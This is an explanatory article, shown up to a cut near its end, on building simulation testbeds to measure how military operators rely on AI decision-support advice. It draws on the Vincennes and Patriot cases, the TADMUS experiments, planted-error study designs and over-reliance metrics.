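# Simulation testbeds for evaluating AI decision-support interfaces for military operators

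## What military AI decision support is and why operators are tested with it

A military decision-support system (DSS) is software that gives a person information, assessments or recommendations to help them make a decision. The operator is whoever uses the output to decide, such as a gunner, an intelligence analyst or a commander. Newer systems use AI to find objects in imagery, rank possible targets and draft plans. Because a human stays responsible for the decision, the result depends on both the software's accuracy and how the operator uses its output, since an operator can accept bad advice or reject good advice.

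Researchers use simulation testbeds to study the operator's role. A testbed combines a simulated task, an AI adviser, an interface and recording tools, so that researchers can compare interfaces under the same conditions. The scenario's designers define the correct answer, known as the ground truth, and deliberately include some wrong advice to see whether the operator checks it. How much a military can learn from such a test depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation reproduces the equipment, task and psychological demands of the real setting, and on its external validity, meaning the degree to which its results hold outside the study.

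### Labels, targets and plans

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that officials and companies have proposed for AI decision support into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Three of those tasks give an operator specific advice. Object labelling software marks and names a vehicle or ship in an image. Target recommendation software combines such labels with other intelligence, ranks possible targets and may match each one with a weapon. Course-of-action (COA) generation software proposes a plan for a military task, such as where and when a battalion should cross a river.

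The three differ in how far an operator can check them. A label appears next to the image it describes, so a trained operator can compare the two. A recommended target also depends on who is using the object, who is nearby, and whether law and orders permit an attack, and much of that information may not be on the screen. A plan has no known correct answer when the operator must choose it because, as Probasco and colleagues point out, no amount of data removes the uncertainty about what an enemy will do. Some companies now offer large language models for drafting plans. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that these models can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it, which can make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

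*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that most military AI decision-support systems were still in research and development in May 2026, but several armed forces had fielded some. The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which applies computer vision and data integration to target identification, and used it in the war against Iran. Ukraine has Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which pool battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues cite a comparison that shows the appeal of such systems, in which twenty people in the US 18th Airborne Corps, working with Maven, performed comparably to a targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff. But a smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

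### One recommendation from sensor to decision

Suppose a drone films the edge of a wood. Software scans the video, draws a box around a vehicle and labels it "rocket launcher", with a confidence score. The operator sees the box, the label and perhaps the score, and can zoom in, replay the footage or correct the label. If the software misses a second vehicle, no box appears around it, and the operator will find it only by watching the raw video.

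Next the software merges the sighting with other data, say a radio intercept and an hour-old radar detection, into one symbol on a map. If the interface allows it, the operator can open the symbol to see which sensors contributed and when. This matters because the merge can be wrong, since the radio may belong to a different vehicle. The software then ranks the launcher against other possible targets and suggests a weapon. The operator sees a list with the launcher at the top and can change the order, ask for the reasons if the interface offers any, or send the drone round again.

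Finally, someone approves, rejects or postpones the strike. That person may be a commander who never saw the video and has only a line of text and a still picture. The text includes three automated conclusions about what the vehicle is, which signals belong to it and how much it matters. The commander can question these conclusions only if the interface gives access to the evidence behind them.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes two modes of the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which goes beyond decision support in the strict sense.

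### Over-reliance, under-reliance and reflection

Automation bias is the tendency to use automated output instead of checking for oneself. Kahn and colleagues follow earlier research in dividing it into two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no alert, as when the operator misses the second launcher in the wood because the software drew no box around it. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as when the operator nominates a timber lorry for attack because the label reads "rocket launcher", even though the logs are visible in the video.

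Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. For example, an operator who has caught the software in one mistake may from then on prefer a quick glance at the footage to the software's labels, even though the labels are right more often. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, so that the launcher goes on the target list and the lorry stays off. A general rise or fall in trust does not achieve this, because an operator who trusts the software less will reject more correct labels as well as more wrong ones.

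Reflective engagement describes how the operator reached an answer. A reflective operator forms their own judgement, checks the advice against evidence and can give reasons for accepting or rejecting it. For example, the operator studies the vehicle's outline, compares it with a second sensor and can explain why it is a launcher. Tests need to distinguish reflective engagement from accuracy because an operator who clicks "accept" on everything will be right whenever the software is right, and their score doesn't measure judgement until the test presents a planted error. A careful operator with poor evidence can also reflect and still be wrong.

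### What the crew of the Vincennes saw

The US Navy began testing operators this way because one of its cruisers shot down an airliner. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed everyone aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew.

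Aegis accurately tracked the aircraft, recording a steady climb and only a Mode III transponder code, which any civilian or military aircraft can send. Identifying the aircraft's type remained a human judgement. In his endorsement of the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this. Later accounts have credited Aegis with more than it did. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, write that it correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this output, which would make the case a plain example of algorithm aversion, but the inquiry contradicts them.

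The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter came from an indicator separate from the main track data. On it, the crew member responsible for identification saw a Mode II code, a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators concluded that the equipment's design was the probable cause. The crew member had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the indicator kept interrogating the area over an airfield that military aircraft also used. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and the crew kept that identification, although Aegis itself never recorded the code.

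In roughly the last half-minute before the decision to fire, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending. Aegis recorded it at 12,950 feet and climbing at missile launch, but several crew members remembered about 7,800 feet. The petty officer's own readout would have shown the altitude increasing. Navy medical specialists suggested that this may have been "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story discards data that do not fit it. The officer advising the captain on air defence also had a readout, but he did not look at it and passed the reports on. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. The captain was watching the gunboats, and the large shared screens could not show altitude in real time. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire.

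The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that any single piece of information would have decided the outcome in so little time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired had he relied only on the ship's own data system. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion fully describes the crew's behavior, because they believed one stray machine reading, overlooked several accurate ones and, most of all, believed each other. The first public account was also wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted Crowe's early statements that the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor with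 Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside it.

Many of the officers' recommendations concerned displays. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to make the interrogation area follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted research on stress aboard ships with such complex systems. Crist suggested building measures of human effectiveness into simulated battles.

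### The TADMUS experiments

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego ran it jointly with the Naval Training Systems Center in Orlando, and the Office of Naval Technology sponsored it. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, name the USS Stark as a second case behind the programme. The Stark's commander took an incoming aircraft to be harmless and lost members of his crew in the attack, so a display that only made crews slower to fire would not have helped him.

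Hutchins and colleagues also explain that judging an unknown aircraft remained hard even with more data, because most of the roughly twelve variables an officer would ideally consider can have the same values for threats and non-threats. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and are warier of one below 10,000. Between those altitudes, where Flight 655 was flying, officers can tell little from altitude alone.

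The programme's first tests put experienced officers through simulated coastal scenarios with the Navy's existing displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* that officers confused track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat through the whole scenario, whatever new information came in. Even in a laboratory, where nobody was in danger, the officers made recognisably the same errors as the crew of the Vincennes.

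The team then built a new display. It plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so officers no longer had to remember them. A panel called the basis for assessment listed the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft and the assumptions behind that view. The designers left as much of the decision as possible to the officers. Eight expert teams, each centred on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios in a medium-fidelity simulator of a ship's combat information centre. Each team had the new display in two scenarios and only its usual equipment in the other two, and the researchers varied the order.

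With the display, teams identified significantly more of the contacts that a separate panel of five experts had judged critical, early and midway through the scenario. The difference had disappeared by the late stage, possibly because the dangerous contacts were obvious by then. Teams also took significantly more of the required defensive actions on time and did less talking to clarify what was happening. The display did not change how often they warned aircraft or illuminated them with radar.

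The sample of eight teams was small, and Morrison and colleagues could not separate the effect of one panel from that of another. More importantly, they did not show objectively that the display reduced attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, the error that started the programme. Officers rated the evidence panel highly as a guard against such attacks, but the objective gains were in spotting threats and defending against them. The researchers also did not measure whether officers would notice if the display's own assessment was wrong. TADMUS set the pattern of testing experienced operators in realistic scenarios with and without the new interface, but testing how people handle bad advice also requires planted errors.

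### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fifteen years after the Vincennes, the Patriot system's own classification failed, and Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft crossed the same skies about 41,000 times. The Board also blamed the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft, which performed very poorly, and weak data links that could leave a battery isolated.

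The Tornado is the closer match to over-reliance. The system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. The F-18 was hit despite a human check added after that first loss. Hawley recounts that units had put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile hit the F-18. The check failed because the officer either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in.

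Hawley, an Army psychologist, had described the dangers of this way of operating in an unpublished 1992 paper. He faults the Army for naive trust in the system and for cutting crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army acknowledged in a briefing that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

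### Approval without judgement

US air-defence systems such as Patriot had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that no one ever clearly defined the phrase, and that in practice developers and commanders could satisfy it with "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the formal rules.

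An approver adds judgement only by bringing something the software has not already supplied, such as another source of evidence, knowledge of where the software tends to fail, or time to look again. An officer who sees only a recommendation and a confidence score, with seconds to respond, has none of these and will approve the recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Human judgement is also limited when software helps select targets earlier in the process, because a commander who can remove names from a list still has no say over how they got there. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reported Israeli practice that software involved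 in identifying, selecting and nominating targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

More manual control is not always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy instructs to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it better. The pilot remains responsible. But engineers can test a catapult launch repeatedly against a known correct outcome, while a commander choosing targets in a war has no comparable test.

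Experts disagree about how to address empty approval. Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training, and CSET recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations. The Defense Science Board wanted changes to Patriot's software and displays as well as its training. Interface designers have gone further with cognitive forcing, which requires operators to complete a mental step, such as recording their own decision, before they can see or accept the advice. A testbed can compare these remedies on the same task, which an accident inquiry cannot do.

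Governments have committed to dealing with automation bias but have not settled on a remedy. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In the passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The May 2025 provisional text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons would similarly have states take measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible. The group covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves, so any agreement it reaches may not apply to software that only advises a human. Neither passage specifies how much error may remain for the bias to count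 as mitigated, or mentions operators who wrongly reject good advice.

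## How a testbed is built: scenario, simulated adviser and planted errors

A testbed has six parts, which researchers decide on in roughly this order: a task with a known answer, an engine that runs the scenario, an AI adviser, the interfaces under comparison, a log of what the operator does, and a briefing. Mistakes in the early parts affect the later ones. If the task has no known answer, for instance, even a perfect log will not show whether an operator was right to accept the advice.

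### The task and its ground truth

Ground truth is most certain for object labelling, because researchers can park a known vehicle in a field and film it from a drone. For a target recommendation, the designers must also write down the rules of engagement, who is nearby and what the operator may know, and two qualified officers may still disagree about the correct answer. For a plan, designers can rely only on expert opinion or the outcome of a simulated battle, and the outcome is a poor guide to any single decision because a bad plan can succeed by luck.

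*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026) used an outcome score. Participants commanded the protection of a political convoy crossing hostile territory, with simulated drones searching for missiles ahead of it. Half of the score came from the convoy's remaining health, 35% from the time taken and 15% from reporting air strikes that were running late. Researchers can use such a score to rank whole missions, but not to determine whether a participant was right to accept a particular piece of advice. Time was also scored by rank among the 35 participants, so finishing a second ahead of the next person earned as many points as finishing ten minutes ahead.

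Scoring rules also affect behaviour. Jei and colleagues explained the priorities to participants beforehand, which is fair. But an operator who knows that speed makes up a third of the score has a reason to accept advice quickly. An interface that slows people down will then look worse than it might in a task where speed matters less.

### The scenario engine

The scenario engine is the software that moves the vehicles, generates the sensor readings and works out what happens after each decision. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) list what they needed from one: a software interface through which an AI can read the situation and send commands, faster-than-real-time simulation, many parallel runs, randomised conditions, and realistic terrain, visibility and weapons. They found no simulator with all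 of these and adapted the strategy game *StarCraft II* and a military simulator called OpSim.

They were designed to train artificial commanders, and testing people has different requirements. Running faster than real time doesn't help while someone is at the console, but it lets researchers play a scenario hundreds of times beforehand and discard versions that nobody could win. Random conditions make a trained AI more robust, but in an experiment they can give one group an easier battle than the other. The software interface is just as important for testing people, because the adviser needs data on what is happening in the scenario.

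The hardest problem is branching. An operator who reroutes the convoy in minute three faces a different situation in minute ten from one who did not, and after a few such choices no two participants are making the same decision. Jei and colleagues partly solved this by interrupting each trial twice. They took participants away from the displays, gave them an unrelated map problem, and called them back when the convoy reached a set location, where everyone faced the same decision.

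### Five levels of fidelity

Researchers can present the same decision as a paragraph of text or as a field exercise with real units. Constructive simulation, the middle level in this table, is a battle between computer-generated forces. It can run with or without an operator directing the forces.

| Level | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written vignette | Lowest; hundreds of people can answer online | Almost complete | Low: the text has already picked out what matters |
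| Filmed clip | Low once the footage exists | High: everyone sees the same frames | Good for recognising objects, but the operator cannot affect events |
| Constructive simulation | Moderate to high: software, terrain data and training | Moderate, because events branch | Good for tactics and consequences |
| Command-centre mock-up | High: a room, equipment and hours per person | Moderate | Good for workload, interruptions and competing displays |
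| Live exercise | Highest | Low: weather and other units interfere, and repetition is rare | Highest short of combat |

Spending more on realism does not always produce a better experiment. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes OneSAF, the US Army's best-known simulation of ground forces. Its detailed terrain and equipment make it expensive to set up and run, and even experienced soldiers need considerable training to operate it. That training takes time that could be used to collect data, and participants who are still struggling with the menus may accept advice simply to get through the task. The Army Research Laboratory has built simpler alternatives for developing AI decision aids, including ARL Battlespace, which reduces the battlefield to a small grid.

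In the convoy testbed, the commander stood among three 70-inch touchscreens and a 55-inch tabletop display, and worked with three simulated drone operators and a simulated strike team. Each session lasted three hours and each participant received $50, a total of only $1,750 for all 35 people. Most of the cost is in the room, the software and the staff, which is a reason to use the same testbed for several studies. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes the same convoy mission and set of displays.

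A live exercise is useful for checking whether a result from a cheaper level still holds. It is poorly suited to a first comparison of two interfaces, because a unit will rarely repeat a day's manoeuvres so that researchers can swap the screens. Vignettes are more useful early on, when researchers have twenty ideas for wording a warning and need to discard most of them.

### What experts wanted from a testbed

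Sonalysts, an American company that builds military simulations and training, published three reports in 2023 on choosing a testbed for human-AI teams. The company was interested in training teams rather than testing advice, but its reports are unusually explicit about requirements.

McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed twelve Sonalysts employees with military command-and-control backgrounds. On a five-point scale of agreement, respondents rated the need for realistic coordination and decision-making at 4.50, for varied time pressure at 4.33 and for varied difficulty at 4.25. In written answers, they asked for more data than anyone could absorb, surprise and hostile acts, and control over how clear the information is. They did not need the task to look military so long as it made similar mental demands. Four of the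 twelve opposed giving operators feedback on their performance during the task. The survey did not establish why, but a good reason to withhold feedback in a test of reliance is that giving it after each decision would reveal the planted errors.

A companion report under the same title, also by McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), describes a survey of researchers who study human-AI teams. The company invited nineteen researchers, of whom eleven answered at least part of the survey and eight finished it. They rated recording the operator's actions and the system's states at 4.6 each, and task outcomes at 4.78. One respondent asked for both "actual and scripted machine intelligence", and another wanted tasks hard enough that the AI teammates would perform imperfectly. The advice that most surprised the company was to stop designing a new testbed and use an existing one. Each research group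 had been using its own task, which makes it hard for one group to repeat another's results.

Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) followed that advice in the third report of the series. They boiled 289 survey items down to 23 features and then to eight weighted criteria. Data collection and the cost and speed of implementation carried the most weight, although the scoring formula had ranked implementation low and the team raised it by hand. Two evaluators then scored eleven testbeds out of 150:

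| Testbed | Task | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIST Dragon | Bomb disposal in *Minecraft* | 101 | 101 |
| *Neverwinter Nights* | Role-playing game, adapted for team research | 94 | 106 |
| ASIST Saturn+ | Search and rescue in *Minecraft* | 87 | 95 |
| Blocks World for Teams | Fetching coloured blocks in order | 85 | 78 |
| Black Horizon | Spacecraft manoeuvres | 75 | 85 |

The other six were the cooking game *Overcooked! 2* and research versions of it, and none scored above 66. One evaluator ranked ASIST Dragon first and the other ranked it second, but it was still unreleased, so part of its score reflected planned features.

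These rankings suit a company studying teams of four or more, but a study of one operator with one adviser has different needs. Even so, moving all the weight from team features to the ease of plugging in an AI leaves the top five in the same order by average score. More seriously, none of the 23 features concerns planting errors in the adviser's output. The closest is adjustable "data reliability", which the company added itself, but unreliable sensor data differs from a wrong recommendation based on good data.

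Asiala and colleagues also distinguish physical fidelity (how closely the equipment matches the real equipment) from psychological fidelity (how closely the mental work matches the real work). They consider psychological fidelity alone more acceptable for exploratory research than for work on a specific application. A cooking game can therefore be suitable for studying divided attention, but it is much less useful for comparing two particular targeting displays, because the displays themselves are being tested.

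### Scripted and live advisers

A scripted adviser gives advice that the researchers wrote in advance. On clip 17, it labels a timber lorry as a rocket launcher for every participant given that version of the script. Researchers therefore know exactly how many errors each person saw, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later. A script works well for a series of separate images, but it cannot respond to what the operator does. In a branching battle, it may soon recommend moving a drone that the operator has already lost.

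Some researchers have a hidden person play the adviser, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Asiala and colleagues note its use with *Overcooked! 2*, which has no way to connect an AI. The hidden person can respond to anything the participant does, but may tire, take longer over hard cases or improve with practice, and participants may notice.

A live model is the real software, or something close to it, producing advice during the session. It makes the kinds of mistakes such software makes in use, which invented errors may not match. But researchers cannot schedule these mistakes, and may not recognise them until experts review the output afterwards. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified further difficulties with agentic systems, which pursue a goal through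 many steps and choose their own tools. Language models can give different answers to the same input even under settings that users expect to be deterministic. In a long task, each step builds on the one before, so a small early variation can lead to a different plan. Two participants using the same adviser on the same problem may therefore receive different advice, which makes their results harder to compare.

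An adviser that retains what it learns from each participant also changes from one session to the next, even though its version number stays the same. Researchers can reset it each time, but Richard and colleagues point out that freezing the memory removes part of what makes a system useful if it is meant to carry a picture of the situation from one watch to the next. Resetting therefore gives a cleaner experiment on a system that nobody intends to field.

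A workable compromise is to run the real model beforehand, save its output and build the script from it. The errors are then genuine, and every participant can receive the same ones. Researchers still have to choose which errors to keep, and they should report how common each type was in the original output. A prepared script does not suit long conversations or evolving plans, where the adviser's next response should depend on what the operator says. The live model is hard to avoid in those cases, and researchers must log every model version, input and response.

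### Planting the errors

Good software makes few mistakes, which makes those mistakes hard to study. Suppose 40 operators make 50 decisions each, and 1% of the advice is wrong. Only about 20 of the 2,000 decisions will involve bad advice. If the errors fall at random, roughly 24 of the 40 operators will never see one. If half the operators use each interface, that leaves about ten cases of bad advice per interface. Operators might accept the bad advice in six of ten cases on one interface and three of ten on the other, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

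Raising the error rate to 10% gives 200 observations, and 20% gives 400. But people check more when they expect mistakes, so the operators in the study no longer behave quite like those using a system that is right 99 times in 100. Researchers can recruit far more people, accept a higher error rate and say so, or give each person a long run of correct advice before one error. The last option is close to real use but yields only one observation per session.

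The plausibility of planted errors needs as much care as their frequency. If the adviser labels a cow as a rocket launcher, almost everyone will reject the label, and if it mislabels a lorry that looks identical to a launcher in every frame, almost everyone will accept it. In both cases the two interfaces will appear equally effective. Useful errors mislead some participants but not others. A pilot group that sees the clips without advice can help find them. If most of the group identifies the lorry correctly, participants in the main study who call it a launcher have probably followed the adviser's label.

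The same pilot group also shows whether the evidence needed to catch the error is available. An operator who accepts a wrong label when the vehicle is under a tarpaulin and there is no second sensor has made a reasonable choice, and it would be unfair to count that as over-reliance. Operators must also be able to reach the evidence in the time allowed, and equally easily on both interfaces unless access to evidence is the feature under test.

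The timing of a planted error changes what it measures. A mistake in the first few minutes may lead the operator to doubt the adviser for the rest of the session and reject good advice. A mistake after forty correct recommendations tests whether the operator is still checking. If every participant meets the error at clip 45, the researchers cannot tell whether those who missed it trusted the adviser too much or were tired. Varying the error's position across participants helps separate the two effects.

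Errors should also run in more than one direction. If the software only mistakes lorries for launchers, an operator can avoid being misled by doubting every "launcher" label, without checking anything. The software should also label some launchers as lorries, and a study of omission errors needs vehicles that it fails to mark at all. Real software also tends to fail in particular conditions, such as fog or an unusual angle. Scattering errors evenly over clear images removes this pattern, which an attentive operator could have learned.

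### Interfaces, logs and briefings

The interfaces being compared should differ as little as possible. The TADMUS display of the 1990s changed several panels at once, and its designers could not say which had helped. Jei and colleagues came closer to a single change. Both of their interfaces flashed visual cues when the commander was not looking at an important event, and one added sound. Performance was significantly higher with the sound, but it included both a beep and a spoken message, so the experiment does not show whether the beep alone would have been enough. Because the cues appeared only when the commander was looking elsewhere, attentive participants also received fewer of them.

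For each decision, the log should record what the scenario contained, what advice appeared, what the operator opened or replayed, and what the operator finally chose, all timed by one clock. If the advice and the mouse clicks are timestamped by two computers whose clocks differ by a few seconds, researchers may wrongly conclude that an operator checked the evidence before seeing the advice. Eye trackers capture some of what clicks miss, but only on the screens they cover. The one in the convoy experiment covered the map display but not the other three screens. Looking at a piece of evidence also does not prove that the operator understood it.

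The last step is to brief and train the participants, and doing this badly can spoil the results. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, gave participants in a flight simulator ten minutes of free flying and then ten minutes of practice with the mission materials. Each mission then began with an order modelled on real ones, which set out a fictional conflict, targets, radio call signs and no-fly zones. Jei and colleagues spent 45 to 60 minutes on a tutorial and training, after which participants had to pass a practice mission with at least a quarter of the convoy's health intact, or repeat it. A threshold like this helps prevent confusion about the task from affecting the results.

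The most important part of the briefing is what it says about the adviser. Participants are more likely to accept its advice if told that the software is highly accurate, and more likely to search for errors if told to watch for mistakes. They should all hear the same honest description whichever interface they will use, for example that the software is usually right but can be wrong. During practice, Jei and colleagues talked through sample situations with participants to find the best course of action. This builds understanding, but in a test of advice it could also teach people the experimenters' preferred answers.

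### Comparison conditions and order

Comparing two interfaces only with each other doesn't show whether either is better than no software. A full test therefore has four conditions: the human alone, the AI alone, the human with a plain interface, and the human with the new one. Suppose unaided operators label 80% of vehicles correctly, the software 90%, operators with the plain interface 88%, and operators with the new one 92%. Operators with the plain interface would be more accurate than unaided operators but slightly less accurate than the software alone. Only operators with the new interface would be more accurate than both.

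When researchers plant the adviser's errors, they also set the accuracy of the AI alone. If they make the adviser wrong on 20% of clips to get enough observations, it will score 80% however good the real software is, so beating that score proves little about the fielded system.

Researchers also cannot estimate how a human and an AI will perform together from how each performs alone. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a drone that scouts roads for mines and a ground vehicle that follows. They compared human-only and AI-only versions with several ways of dividing the work, such as human approval of each route or an AI that hands over close decisions. The combined results did not fall between the two baselines, and enlarging the map changed how some arrangements compared with others. The simulated humans were sets of rules, one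 of which modelled growing suspicion after each road reported clear. The study is therefore weak evidence about which arrangement suits real people, though it is good evidence that the arrangement can matter even when the software stays the same.

Participants also differ in skill, so researchers should assign interfaces at random. If each participant uses both interfaces, researchers should counterbalance the order, giving the interfaces in different orders to different people, because people improve with practice and this way practice helps each interface equally. Jei and colleagues counterbalanced both the interface and the scenario.

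Paul and colleagues' pilot study shows the risk of leaving this out. Participants flew essentially the same mission with no assistance, then with a conventional autopilot, then with an AI that recommended when to take over, and then repeated all three in the same order. Average performance was 64%, 81% and 89%, respectively. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because each round began with the unassisted flight and ended with the AI flight. The paper does not report the number of participants, which makes the size of the effect harder still to judge.

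Counterbalancing fails when one interface changes how people use the next. An operator who has spent half an hour recording a judgement before seeing the advice may keep forming one first, even when no longer required to record it. Using a separate group for each interface is safer for such comparisons, but it requires more participants.

### A complete design for an invented study

Suppose an army wants to know whether image analysts accept fewer wrong labels from software when they must give their own answer first. A plain interface shows the software's label as soon as a clip starts. A decide-first interface, a form of cognitive forcing, hides the label until the analyst has chosen "launcher" or "not a launcher", then shows it and lets the analyst change the answer.

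1. **Task.** The researchers film 60 drone clips of vehicles that they have placed themselves, half of them rocket launchers. A pilot group works without advice, and the researchers replace any clip that fewer than 80% of the group identify correctly in 30 seconds.

2. **Groups.** Chance assigns 120 analysts to three groups of 40: no advice, the plain interface and the decide-first interface. All have 30 seconds per clip, so that the decide-first group gains no extra time. The AI-alone score needs no participants, because the script fixes it at 90%.

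3. **Errors.** The adviser is scripted, with wrong labels modelled on a real classifier's mistakes. Each analyst with an adviser receives six wrong labels, three in each direction. Two fall in each third of the session at random positions, but none in the first five clips. The researchers divide the clips into ten sets of six and rotate which set carries the errors. Each clip then has a wrong label for four analysts on each interface and a correct one for the other 36, so an unusually difficult clip cannot distort the comparison.

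4. **Log.** A thermal image of each vehicle sits behind a button, so the log shows who opened it and when. It also records replays, answers and changes of answer.

5. **Briefing.** Every analyst practises on 12 other clips, with feedback, and must get at least nine right. Those with an adviser hear that it is usually right but can be wrong, and meet one wrong label in practice. There is no feedback during the test. Afterwards the researchers explain that they planted the errors.

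The researchers decide in advance to compare how often analysts using each interface accept wrong labels and how often they reject correct ones. Each interface yields 240 responses to wrong advice, six from each analyst. Because an analyst who accepts one wrong label tends to accept others, these responses provide less information than 240 independent ones would. The usual correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of responses per person and r is the correlation between one person's responses. If r is 0.2, the 240 responses provide about as much information as 120 independent ones. That is enough for roughly a 90% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong labels from 50% to 30%.

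The rate at which analysts reject correct advice is hard to estimate precisely. Each interface yields 2,160 responses to correct advice, but they come from only 40 analysts. Assuming the same correlation within each analyst's responses, they provide about as much information as 186 independent responses. If analysts reject correct advice 10 to 15% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between the interfaces is about seven percentage points, so the study could not reliably detect a five-point increase under the decide-first interface. Showing each analyst more clips would barely help, so the army would have to recruit more analysts.

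## How over-reliance and reflective engagement are measured

When advice is either right or wrong and the operator either accepts or rejects it, a decision can end in four ways. Two of them are appropriate reliance. The other two, over-reliance and under-reliance, each have their own rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

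The choice of denominator matters because most advice is right. If five of 100 recommendations are wrong and the operator accepts all five, over-reliance affects 5% of all decisions, but the over-reliance rate, calculated from wrong recommendations alone, is 100%.

Researchers can measure errors of omission in the same way. Unmarked video in effect tells the operator that no vehicles are there, so the omission rate is the share of vehicles missed by the software that the operator also missed. Researchers can't calculate either rate for a plan with no known right answer, so they can record only how often operators adopt the plan and how they examine it.

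### Two interfaces with the same score

Suppose operators receive 100 recommendations on each of two interfaces, and 80 of the 100 are right. The question is a simple one, launcher or not, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer has chosen the right one. (With three types of vehicle, an operator could reject a wrong label and still pick another wrong one.)

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
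| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 30% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 82% |
| d' (telling right advice from wrong) | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| c (leaning towards accepting or rejecting) | −1.08 | −0.26 |

A study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between the interfaces, since both are two points better than the software alone. But operators using A let through more than twice as many of the software's mistakes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical case. Two kinds of explanation raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, one by cutting the share of advice that people accept from 50% to 30%, the other by raising it to 90%.

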